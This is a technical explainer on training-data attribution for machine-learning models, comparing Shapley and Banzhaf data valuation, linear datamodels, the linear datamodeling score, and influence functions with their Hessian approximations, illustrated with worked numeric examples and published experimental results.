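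Wang and Jia studied a different source of noise, the randomness of training. They valued CIFAR-10 images in five runs with different seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

Data Banzhaf defines a safety margin to explain the difference. Suppose that, at every subset size, example $i$ is better than example $j$ by at least $\tau$ on average. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the utilities that could reverse their ranking, measured as the square root of the sum of squared errors over all $2^n$ subsets. It equals $\tau$ for leave-one-out and $\tau \, 2^{n/2 - 1}$ for the Banzhaf value, the largest of any semivalue. With ten examples, the margin is about $5.8\tau$ for Shapley and $16\tau$ for Banzhaf. Leave-one-out does badly because changing just two utilities can reverse a ranking.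 The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially with $n$, but so does the number of utilities, so an error of only $\tau/2$ in every utility always adds up to exactly the margin.

The Banzhaf value also takes less compute to estimate. Feldman and Zhang's estimator works almost unchanged, except that each example enters a subset with probability one half, so the subsets hold about 50% of the data instead of 70%. Wang and Jia prove that no way of sampling subsets makes the estimator's difference of averages equal the Shapley value.

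The Banzhaf value's stability helped more with weighting training examples than with finding mislabelled ones. When Wang and Jia used the scores to decide how often a neural network should train on each example, Banzhaf gave the best or joint-best accuracy on 11 of 13 datasets. When they used the scores to find mislabelled examples, it came first on only six. Its F1 score for this task on MNIST was 0.193, where random guessing would have scored about 0.1.

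### Do the axioms fit the question?

The axioms were designed for dividing a payoff. Jia and colleagues faced this kind of problem in a clinical trial at the Stanford Hospital, where patients upload encrypted medical records and a buyer pays to train a model on them. The fee has to be divided among the patients, so efficiency is a natural requirement.

The efficiency axiom matters less to a developer who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, because the developer isn't dividing up money. Kwon and Zou point out that multiplying every value by the same constant leaves the ranking unchanged. But without efficiency, every score in the table above satisfies the remaining axioms, including leave-one-out, so the choice between them has to depend on what the scores are for and how noisy they are.

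The Shapley value also doesn't directly predict what will happen if the developer changes the data. In the three-example case, $a$ has a value of 0.3, but removing it doesn't lower performance. The values of $a$ and $c$ add up to 0.6, but removing both lowers performance by only 0.3. The values of $a$ and $b$ also add up to 0.6, and removing both does lower performance by that amount.

Even for payments, the axioms can have awkward results. Suppose the owner of $a$ submits a second copy. Three identical examples now share the 0.6 and get 0.2 each, so the owner's total rises from 0.3 to 0.4 although the model is no better. Ghorbani and Zou don't propose paying people exactly according to their Shapley values.

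Another problem is that the values depend heavily on very small training sets. When examples are added one at a time, in any order, their credits add up to the utility reached so far. If a model trained on a random tenth of the data reaches 90% of the final utility, then 90% of the credit comes from training sets no larger than a tenth of the full one. An example that helps a model with almost no data may add little to the full model, and an unusual example may be useful only once the model has learned the common cases.

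It may not even be clear how to train on such small sets. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a linear regression with 1,000 records and 100 variables. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution on subsets of fewer than 100 records, and the Shapley value gives those subsets a tenth of its weight. The analyst could switch to a regularised regression for them or treat the model as untrained. This choice changes the values but not the model trained on the full data. Diehl and Wilson note that one widely used software package ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default. They also show that a dishonest analyst could, with little computation, search through such reasonable-looking choices for one that favours particular contributors.

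The Banzhaf value largely avoids this problem because it gives tiny subsets almost no weight. It may also be less sensitive to the choice of performance measure. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) compared rankings under different performance measures and found that those based on Banzhaf weights were the most stable on nearly every dataset. However, Banzhaf values still describe models trained on about half the data, not the model trained on all of it.

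### Choosing training data by Shapley value

Shapley values have been most successful at identifying bad data. In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 pictures of skin lesions through a web search and used them to train a classifier for photographs taken by experts. They removed the pictures with negative values and weighted the rest by value. Accuracy on new expert photographs rose from 29.6% to 37.8%.

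Choosing the best training set of a given size is harder when most of the data is good. The usual method is to take the examples with the highest Shapley values, but several studies found this no better than choosing at random. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can happen.

Suppose that $a$, $b$ and $c$ were all different and each added 0.3 to any subset. Their Shapley values would still be 0.3 each. Training on $a$ and $b$ would then give a utility of 0.6, and so would training on $a$ and $c$. But in the original table, $a$ and $b$ reach 0.6 while $a$ and $c$ reach 0.9. Someone who has only the Shapley values can't tell these cases apart, so they can't know when $a$ and $c$ are the better pair.

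Wang and colleagues prove that, for any set of Shapley values and any two training subsets, one utility function that produces those values scores the first subset higher and another scores the second higher. So in the worst case, no method of comparing subsets by Shapley values alone can do better than random guessing. The same is true of leave-one-out and Banzhaf values. But the proof allows any utility function, including ones that no real learning algorithm would produce, so it doesn't mean that selecting data by these values must fail in practice.

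They also identify conditions under which it works. If the dataset consists of good and bad examples, and replacing a bad example with a good one never makes the model worse, then the highest Shapley values pick out the good examples. More generally, selection is optimal at every size if the utility has the form

$$v(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big)$$

where each example has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ is an increasing function. If $f$ changes nothing, this is a linear datamodel. The three-example table doesn't fit this form. Since $a$ alone is better than $c$ alone, $a$ would need the larger weight, but adding $c$ to $a$ helps more than adding $b$, which is identical to $a$. A fixed weight can't represent the fact that an example becomes less useful once its copy is present.

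Experiments with logistic regression were consistent with this analysis. On clean datasets, training on the examples with the highest Shapley values worked slightly better or worse than training on random subsets, and much worse than training on the best of 50,000 random subsets. When Wang and colleagues flipped a large share of the labels, Shapley-based selection matched or beat the best random subset.

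A developer can check in advance whether selection is likely to work by fitting the formula above to the utilities already collected while estimating the Shapley values. Across 200 versions of each dataset with different amounts of label noise, selection worked better when the formula fitted well, and results varied widely when it fitted badly. Wang and colleagues are less confident that fit quality can be compared between datasets from different domains.

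## Datamodels: predicting a model's output from its training subset

The usual datamodel is linear. It gives each training example a weight and predicts a model's output on one query by adding up the weights of the examples in the training subset. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas and colleagues fitted the weights to the results of real retraining. Their aim was accurate prediction, whereas the Shapley value is derived from rules for dividing credit.

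### Fitting the regression

The method has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each with the same fraction $\alpha$ of the examples.
2. Train a new model from scratch on each subset.
3. Run every model on the query and record its output.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts this output from which examples were in the subset.

With $m$ subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, the last step finds the intercept $w_0$ and the weights $w_i$ that minimise

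$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \Big( w_0 + \sum_{i \in S_k} w_i - v(S_k) \Big)^2 + \gamma \sum_i |w_i|$$

The first term is the average squared error of the predictions. The second, a lasso penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that only a few examples matter much to any one query. The penalty's strength, $\gamma$, is chosen using held-out subsets. Without the penalty, a regression on 300,000 models predicted outputs for new subsets less accurately than a penalised regression on 10,000.

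Ilyas and colleagues chose to predict the margin, which is the classifier's raw score for the correct label minus its highest score for any wrong one, so it is positive when the classifier is right. Recording only whether each model was right would have lost information. For more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, either every model was right or every model was wrong, so a regression would have had no variation to fit.

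They applied the method to CIFAR-10 and to Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a set of satellite photographs in 62 categories of land use. In all they trained nearly four million networks:

| Share of data in each subset | CIFAR-10 models | Their accuracy | FMoW models | Their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | none | |
| 20% | 750,000 | 81.6% | 375,000 | 14.7% |
| 50% | 300,000 | 89.6% | 150,000 | 26.0% |
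| 75% | 600,000 | 91.8% | 300,000 | 31.2% |

This was feasible because the networks were small and the code was fast. A CIFAR-10 model took 17 seconds to train on half the data, so a machine with eight graphics processors could train all 300,000 models in about a week. Ilyas and colleagues used the same models to fit a separate datamodel for each of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each training image, they ignored the subsets that contained it.

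### How accurate the predictions are

On subsets held out from the regression, the predicted margins correlated with the true margins at more than 0.99, after each true margin was averaged over 100 models. But this figure pools all the queries, and some images are easy and have a large margin whatever the subset. A datamodel can therefore achieve much of this correlation just by predicting each image's average margin.

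In a comparison in its appendix, *Datamodels* reports the rank correlation between predicted and true outputs, computed for each CIFAR-10 test image and then averaged over images. Datamodels fitted to 100,000 models scored 0.32. Training noise probably explains much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1. Based on the noise that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.48 if the true outputs came from single runs.

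The same comparison includes Feldman and Zhang's differences of averages. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for subsets of half the data, these differences converge to the weights of an unpenalised regression, up to a constant factor. With 100,000 models, the differences scored 0.053 when the output was whether the model was right and 0.213 when the output was the margin. The penalised regression, also using the margin, scored 0.32.

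Removing examples deliberately is a harder test, since the regression was fitted only to random subsets. For 300 CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training images that seemed relevant to the query and retrained 20 times without each group. The sum of the removed weights had a rank correlation with the actual change in margin of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on FMoW. Both figures also pool different queries and group sizes. When up to a fifth of the training set was removed, the predictions were less precise but still correlated strongly with the results.

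### How the weights depend on subset size

In the three-example table, suppose each example enters the training set independently with probability $p$. Adding $a$ raises the utility by 0.6 if its copy $b$ is missing, which has probability $1 - p$, and by nothing otherwise. The fitted weight of $a$ is therefore $0.6(1 - p)$, and $b$ has the same weight. Example $c$ always adds 0.3, so its weight is 0.3.

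| $p$ | Weight of $a$ and of $b$ | Weight of $c$ | Predicted drop if both copies go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.3 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| approaching 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The real drops are 0.6 for the pair and 0 for a single copy. The fit at $p = 0.5$ therefore predicts the correct drop for the pair but not for the single copy. As $p$ approaches 1, its prediction becomes correct for the single copy but wrong for the pair.

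For any utility function and any $p$ between 0 and 1, the unpenalised weight of example $i$ is

$$w_i(p) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} p^{|S|} (1-p)^{n-1-|S|} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

This is the average marginal contribution of $i$ when each of the other examples is present with probability $p$. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* and showed that a lasso penalty shrinks the weights and sets the small ones to zero.

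The formula connects the main retraining methods. As $p$ approaches 1, only the full set without $i$ keeps any weight, so $w_i(p)$ tends to the leave-one-out effect. At $p = 1/2$ every subset counts equally, which gives the Banzhaf value. Averaging over all $p$ gives the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 w_i(p) \, dp$$

This works because the integral of $p^{s}(1-p)^{n-1-s}$ is $\frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{s}^{-1}$, which is the weight the Shapley formula gives to a subset of size $s$. For $a$, the average of $0.6(1-p)$ is 0.3, as before. The game theorist Guillermo Owen found this link in the 1970s, and *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses it to calculate exact Shapley values.

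Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, used the link to estimate such averages with one regression. They draw a new $p$ for each subset and enter each example as $1/p$ if it is present and $-1/(1-p)$ if it is absent, up to a constant factor. The fitted weights are proportional to the average of $w_i(p)$ over the chosen values of $p$. If only $k$ of the $n$ examples matter, the number of models needed grows roughly as $k \log n$.

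They had a practical reason for varying $p$. In one experiment they planted malicious examples in CIFAR-10 to cause a particular wrong prediction. Removing a random half of the training data didn't weaken the attack. The planted examples made a difference only in subsets with roughly 10% to 50% of the data, a range nobody could have known in advance.

Ilyas and colleagues used subsets of a fixed size, so the formula above describes their weights only approximately. The approximation should be good for large datasets. If each of 50,000 images were included with probability one half, the subset size would typically be within a few hundred of 25,000. When the size is fixed, adding the same amount to every weight and lowering the intercept to match leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the penalty determines the overall level of the weights.

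The choice of fraction also affects which training examples get the largest weights. For one CIFAR-10 test image, the datamodel fitted at 10% gave its largest weights to a set of near-duplicates that the datamodel fitted at 50% missed, because each copy gets less weight as subsets grow. But if a prediction depends on two or three unusual images, a 10% subset usually leaves them out, and the regression has trouble separating their effect from that of larger groups.

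Ilyas and colleagues checked this reasoning on simulated data with 125 examples and 150 features, with each feature appearing in 10% to 50% of the examples. They removed all the examples that shared a feature and compared the real effect with the predicted one. Large subsampling fractions gave the best predictions for rare features, and small fractions gave the best predictions for common ones.

### Why a linear fit can work

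Ilyas and colleagues had little explanation for why a sum of fixed weights should predict the result of training a neural network. Saunshi and colleagues offered one based on harmonic analysis, which breaks a complicated function into simple components. Let $z_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. For each group $A$ of examples, define

$$\varphi_A = \prod_{i \in A} \frac{z_i - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

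Once we average over the random seed, any utility function is a sum of these components, each with a coefficient $c_A$. The component for the empty group is the average utility. Those for single examples form the linear part, and those for larger groups represent interactions. Because the components are uncorrelated, the best linear fit keeps the average and the single-example components unchanged and drops the rest. Its mean squared error is therefore the sum of $c_A^2$ over all groups of two or more examples.

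The three-example case has only one interaction, between $a$ and $b$. Its coefficient is $-0.6p(1-p)$, or $-0.15$ at $p = 0.5$. The linear fit is then $0.15$ plus $0.3$ for each example present, and it differs from the true utility by exactly 0.15 on all eight subsets.

To see when interactions are small, take one random training set and make a second by keeping each example's status (present or absent) with probability $\rho$ and otherwise drawing it again. Saunshi and colleagues define noise stability as the average product of the two utilities. It equals

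$$h(\rho) = \sum_A \rho^{|A|} c_A^2$$

so redrawing reduces the contribution of larger groups more. Let $\bar{h}(\rho)$ be the stability divided by its maximum, $h(1)$, and let $R$ be the share of $h(1)$ due to interactions. The other components contribute at most $1 - R$ to $\bar{h}(\rho)$, and the interactions at most $\rho^2 R$. Rearranging gives

$$R \le \frac{1 - \bar{h}(\rho)}{1 - \rho^2}$$

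If $\bar{h}(0.05)$ is 0.95, for example, interactions make up at most about 5% of the total. Saunshi and colleagues expect high stability with large training sets because two large random samples from the same source should produce similar models.

This also lets them estimate the error of the best datamodel without fitting it. They measure the stability at several values of $\rho$, fit a polynomial and use it to estimate the share due to interactions. The number of models needed depends on the desired precision but not on the size of the training set. For almost half of 1,000 test images, the estimated share was below 10%. The fit was best for images that the models confidently got right or wrong, and much worse for those near the decision boundary.

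These results are weaker than they may look, because the total includes the average utility. An image whose margin is always large and hardly changes between subsets will have a small $R$ even if the linear weights explain little of the remaining variation. At $\rho = 0.05$ the two training sets are almost independent, so high stability mainly means that the output doesn't depend much on the subset.

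### Where interactions break it

Saunshi and colleagues describe a case where linearity fails badly. Suppose a classifier gets a query right exactly when more than half of a set of related examples are in its training data. With eleven related examples and $p = 0.9$, removing one matters only if exactly five of the other ten are present, so each example's weight is about 0.0015 and the eleven weights add up to 0.016. But removing all eleven from the full set takes the classifier from always right to always wrong, an effect of 1. The gap between the group effect and the summed weights grows exponentially with the number of examples removed.

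This may explain why the margin works better than the probability of a correct answer. As the probability nears 1, extra examples barely change it, but the margin can keep growing. If the probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve in the number of related examples, its log-odds, which are closely related to the margin, are exactly linear in that number.

Changing the output doesn't help when a model needs several pieces of information at once. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on a task that required combining three arithmetic relations, such as "add 4" and "add 7". The training data came in 24 groups. Groups for the same relation could replace each other, while groups for different relations were useful only together.

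The table gives the normalised squared error of each datamodel on unseen subsets:

| Datamodel | 512 subsets observed | 1,024 subsets observed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| With pairwise interactions | 0.467 | 0.348 |
| Tensor network (CP version) | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| Tensor network (tensor-train version) | 0.188 | 0.071 |

Doubling the number of subsets barely improved the linear datamodel, because the relationship it was fitting was not linear. The tensor networks can represent interactions among many groups with relatively few parameters if those interactions have a simple structure.

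The advantage was smaller on less artificial tasks. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters on facts about people's sports and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance between subsets, and a single tensor network explained 67%. Interactions may also matter more in these experiments than in those of Ilyas and colleagues, because removing one of 10 or 24 groups is a much larger change than removing one of 50,000 images.

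### What datamodels have been used for

Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to measure how fragile individual predictions are. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they removed the training images with the largest datamodel weights and retrained to see how many removals made the classifier get the test image wrong. Removing about 200 training images, 0.4% of the total, was enough for about half of the test images. Fewer than 40 were enough for a fifth of them, whereas the best alternative search method needed more than 600. By contrast, removing 25,000 images at random lowers overall accuracy only from 93.0% to 89.6%. Predictions were even more sensitive to wrong labels, and mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction for half of the test images.

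Training images with large weights also tend to look like the query, so datamodels can help find test images that have leaked into the training set. Ilyas and colleagues showed people each CIFAR-10 test image alongside the training images with the largest weights. For about 10% of the test images, most viewers judged that at least one training image showed the same scene. The list of weights can also serve as a description of the query, and grouping images with similar lists produced clusters with shared visual features.

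Heidari and colleagues point to two later applications: *ModelDiff* (2023) compares learning algorithms, and *DsDm* (2024) selects training data. A linear datamodel makes selection easy to compute, because the developer only has to add up each example's weights over the queries that matter and take the examples with the highest totals. This method can still select poorly when the data contains copies. Suppose the developer wants the best two of the three examples in the table. Using a datamodel fitted at $p = 0.1$, the developer would choose both copies, for a utility of 0.6. At $p = 2/3$, which matches the size of the selected set, the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so the developer would choose $c$ and one copy, for a utility of 0.9.

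Nobody can train a very large model hundreds of thousands of times, so a developer selecting data for one would have to fit the datamodel on smaller models and hope that it transfers. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on a small scale, using datamodels fitted on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, to predict the effects of removing data from the deeper ResNet-18. The predictions were still accurate, though less so than for ResNet-9. The researchers had expected some transfer because different networks tend to make similar mistakes. But ResNet-18 is also small, and the result may not carry over to large language models.

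### The linear datamodeling score

Datamodels also led to the most common test of other attribution methods. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, which introduces a cheaper approximation to datamodels, proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It measures how well a method's scores predict the results of retraining on random subsets. For one query, let $\tau_i$ be the score that the method gives to example $i$. The LDS is

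$$\text{LDS} = \rho_s \Big( \big\{ v(S_k) \big\}_{k=1}^{m}, \; \Big\{ \sum_{i \in S_k} \tau_i \Big\}_{k=1}^{m} \Big)$$

where $S_1, \dots, S_m$ are random subsets of a fixed size and $\rho_s$ is the Spearman rank correlation. Researchers usually average the result over many queries.

Suppose a method gives four training examples the scores 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and we retrain on four subsets of two:

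| Examples in the subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the first two subsets, so the LDS is $1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4(4^2 - 1)} = 0.8$. Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated rankings would give 0 on average.

Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough to compute the LDS, compared with the tens or hundreds of thousands needed to fit accurate datamodels. Using few subsets biases the usual estimate of the LDS, but Vary and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, a simple correction made an estimate from 32 subsets as accurate as an uncorrected one from 96.

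A method does well on the LDS if the sums of its scores rank random training subsets correctly by the model output they produce. Linear datamodels are fitted to do something close to this, and Park and colleagues treat them as a compute-intensive "oracle" for comparing other methods. The LDS does not measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. Multiplying every score by ten does not change the LDS, so a method can have a high LDS and still badly misjudge how much removing examples will change the output.

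The LDS also depends on the size of the subsets. In the three-example table, the leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0.3. They rank the subsets of two correctly, which gives an LDS of 1, but among the subsets of one they rank $c$ first when it is actually the worst, which gives an LDS of $-1$.

Adding up scores also discards interactions. The three exact Shapley values are all 0.3, so every subset of two has the same sum and the LDS is undefined, even though the utilities of these subsets differ. Heidari and colleagues measured this effect on a version of their arithmetic task with eight groups of training data. A nonlinear datamodel's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the results of retraining. Summing the Shapley values calculated from the same datamodel gave an LDS of 0.386.

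Random subsets are also a poor test of influence from very common features. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which studies how image generators learn concepts, gives the example of a face dataset where many attributes appear in more than half of the pictures. Removing half the data leaves plenty of pictures with such an attribute, so the generator can still produce it. That ability may drop sharply once enough of those pictures are gone. The paper therefore checks whether the highest-scoring training images contain the concept. This avoids retraining, but it doesn't test whether those images caused the generator to learn the concept.

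## Influence functions: derivation and computation

Fitting a datamodel can take hundreds of thousands of training runs, but an influence function needs only one trained model, because it replaces retraining with a derivative.

### Deriving the formula

Training minimises the average loss, $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_j \ell(\theta, z_j)$. Suppose we give example $z_i$ an extra weight $\epsilon$ and train again. The new parameters are

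$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[ L(\theta) + \epsilon \, \ell(\theta, z_i) \big]$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this gives the original parameters, $\hat\theta$. At $\epsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels the example's own term in the average, which amounts to removing the example. This assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, because otherwise $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$ could refer to several models.

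At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla \ell(\hat\theta(\epsilon), z_i) = 0$$

This assumes that training has converged. If the developer stopped early, the equation fails even at $\epsilon = 0$.

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives

$$H \, \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z_i) = 0$$

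where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$, the matrix of its second derivatives. If $H$ is invertible, we can solve for the parameter change:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z_i)$$

Giving an example extra weight moves the parameters to lower that example's loss, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They move furthest in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, because moving that way barely raises the average loss on the other examples. If the average loss is completely flat in some direction, $H$ has no inverse and the formula is undefined.

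To estimate the effect of removal, we multiply the derivative by $-1/n$. This assumes that the change is small enough to extrapolate in a straight line from $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = -1/n$. The chain rule then converts the parameter change into a change in the model's behaviour. If the utility is the negated loss on a query $q$, the estimated leave-one-out effect is

$$\mathcal{I}_i = \frac{1}{n} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z_i)$$

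With this sign, a positive score means the example helps with the query, as in leave-one-out. Many papers use the opposite sign. For example, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) differentiates the query's loss with respect to $\epsilon$, so its positive scores mark harmful examples. Some papers also omit the factor $1/n$, which doesn't change the ranking.

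Deep networks violate most of these assumptions, which is one reason why their influence scores often disagree with the results of retraining.

### The mean of three numbers

Extrapolating to full removal can cause large errors in a small dataset, even when all the assumptions about the minimum hold. Suppose we fit a mean to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by minimising the average of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The minimum is at 3, where the gradient for the number 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$ and the Hessian is 1, so the predicted change from removing the 6 is $\frac{1}{3} \times 1 \times (-3) = -1$. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the real change is $-1.5$.

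The error arises because removing an example also removes its curvature. Each of the three numbers contributes a curvature of 1 to the total loss. The influence function divides the gradient of $-3$ by the full curvature of 3, but the curvature after the removal is only 2, so the correct answer is $-3/2$.

The leverage of the 6, its share of the curvature, is $1/3$. Dividing the prediction by one minus the leverage gives the exact value, $-1/(1 - 1/3) = -1.5$. Welsch and Kuh found this relationship for linear regression in 1977.

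The influence function also predicts equal and opposite effects for adding and removing a point. It predicts that adding a second 6 would raise the mean by 1, but the actual increase is 0.75.

The chain rule introduces a separate error. Suppose the query is a new observation of 2. Its loss is 0.5 when the mean is 3 and 0.125 when the mean is 1.5, so removing the 6 lowers the loss by 0.375. The influence function predicts a fall of 1, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.5 and can't go below zero. The leverage correction makes the prediction worse, giving a fall of 1.5. It corrects the parameter but still treats the query's loss as a linear function of the parameter. Evaluating the loss at the corrected parameter, 1.5, would give the right answer, but in a large network that would mean running the query through a different model for every training example.

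### Rescaled influence functions

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) applies the leverage correction to machine-learning models. It starts from the Newton step, which approximates the loss on the remaining data by a quadratic and moves to the quadratic's minimum. This requires a new Hessian inverse for each group of removed examples. The method instead computes a separate Newton step for removing each example and adds up the steps for a group.

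For logistic regression, the rescaled score is the ordinary one divided by $1 - h_i$, where

$$h_i = \hat{y}_i (1 - \hat{y}_i) \, x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the example's input, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted probability, and $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. The correction takes one extra multiplication by $H^{-1}$ per example, which added negligible running time in the experiments.

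The correction matters most when a model has many parameters relative to the number of examples. Without regularisation, the leverages sum to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. One dataset in the experiments has 1,600 sound recordings with 512 features each, so its average leverage could be as high as 0.32, which would make a typical influence score about a third too small.

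Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions on five datasets of images, emails and sounds. They removed 0.1% to 5% of the training examples, either at random or in clusters, and refitted the model each time. In essentially every case the rescaled predictions were close to the real changes, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated them. The two methods agreed when there was much more data than parameters, or when strong regularisation kept the curvature from changing much.

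In another experiment, a test image was added to the training set with the wrong label, as an attacker might do. Ordinary influence functions underestimated how much this image affected the model's prediction, so a search for suspicious examples could miss it. The rescaled scores were much more accurate.

These experiments used fixed features and convex losses. The definition extends to neural networks, but the correction accounts only for the change in curvature, not for violations of the other assumptions.

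### Approximating the Hessian

For a model with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries. Zhu and Cangelosi estimate that forming it takes about $np^2$ operations and inverting it takes about $p^3$. For a model with a billion parameters, storing the Hessian at four bytes per entry would take four million terabytes.

A developer usually has a few queries and many training examples, so it is more efficient to compute $H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, q)$ once for each query. Each training example then needs only its own gradient and a dot product with this vector. The remaining difficulty is computing the vector without forming $H$.

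Most methods first replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix,

$$G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_j J_j^\top C_j J_j$$

where $J_j$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $j$ with respect to the parameters, and $C_j$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. This treats the outputs as linear in the parameters and ignores the curvature of the network itself. The approximation is good when the model fits every training example almost perfectly. For the usual loss functions, $G$ never has negative curvature, which the true Hessian often does when training stops early.

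$G$ can still have flat directions, so researchers add damping, a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix. The inverse then multiplies a direction with curvature $\sigma$ by $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$ instead of $1/\sigma$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the multiplier barely changes for a direction with curvature 1, but falls from 1,000 to about 91 for a direction with curvature 0.001.

These substitutions also change what the formula estimates. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) describes the new target as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). This is the change in parameters when an example gets more or less weight, with a penalty for moving far from the trained model's parameters or predictions.

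**Iterative solvers.** The oldest approach to large models approximates the inverse by a series. For single numbers, $1/0.1 = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots$, and the same idea works for matrices. An algorithm called LiSSA starts from $r_0 = u$, where $u$ is the query's gradient, and repeats

$$r_j = u + \big( I - \alpha (\tilde{G} + \lambda I) \big) r_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde{G}$ is an estimate of $G$ from a mini-batch and $\alpha$ is a step size. Multiplying the result by $\alpha$ gives an estimate of $(G + \lambda I)^{-1} u$. Each iteration costs at least as much as computing a gradient, and the whole procedure starts again for every query.

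Low-curvature directions converge most slowly. The series for $1/0.1$ is within 1% of its limit after 44 terms, but the one for $1/0.001$ needs about 4,600. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* shows that stopping after $J$ iterations has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. Stopping early therefore changes the scores, even if the developer doesn't intend it to.

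**EK-FAC.** Grosse and colleagues used a fixed approximation to $G$ called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). It builds on K-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers so that it can invert each layer's part of the matrix separately. Within a layer, K-FAC assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have a trillion entries. The independence assumption reduces this to two matrices with a million entries each, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. EK-FAC uses the data to measure the curvature along each of the main directions that K-FAC finds, but it can't correct errors in the directions themselves.

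Decomposing the two smaller matrices takes the most computation, on the order of $M^3 + P^3$ operations for a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs. This is done once per model, and each query then takes only a few matrix multiplications. Grosse and colleagues applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, although they scored only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron layers. In tests against the PBRF on smaller models, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster at computing the inverse product. Computing the training gradients then took the most computation, so the researchers processed dozens of queries together and searched only part of the training data.

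### Does better curvature help?

A more accurate Hessian may not produce better scores, since the formula itself is approximate. *Under the Influence* (2026) includes the simplest alternative in its comparison, which drops the Hessian and measures the similarity between the query's gradient and each training gradient. In some published comparisons, this method did better than influence functions computed with LiSSA.

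Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, compared influence scores computed with five versions of the curvature, using networks small enough to compute the full Hessian. They trained classifiers on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and compared the scores with the results of retraining on 100 random subsets, using 50 seeds for each. The full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix had the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS), followed by Gauss-Newton without interactions between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

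The table shows how much each simplification between the full Hessian and K-FAC contributed to the total curvature error and the total fall in LDS for an eight-layer network.

| Simplification | Curvature error, 10 epochs | Fall in LDS, 10 epochs | Curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Fall in LDS, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Ignoring interactions between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
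| EK-FAC's fixed directions | 30% | -2% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC's cruder curvature values | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

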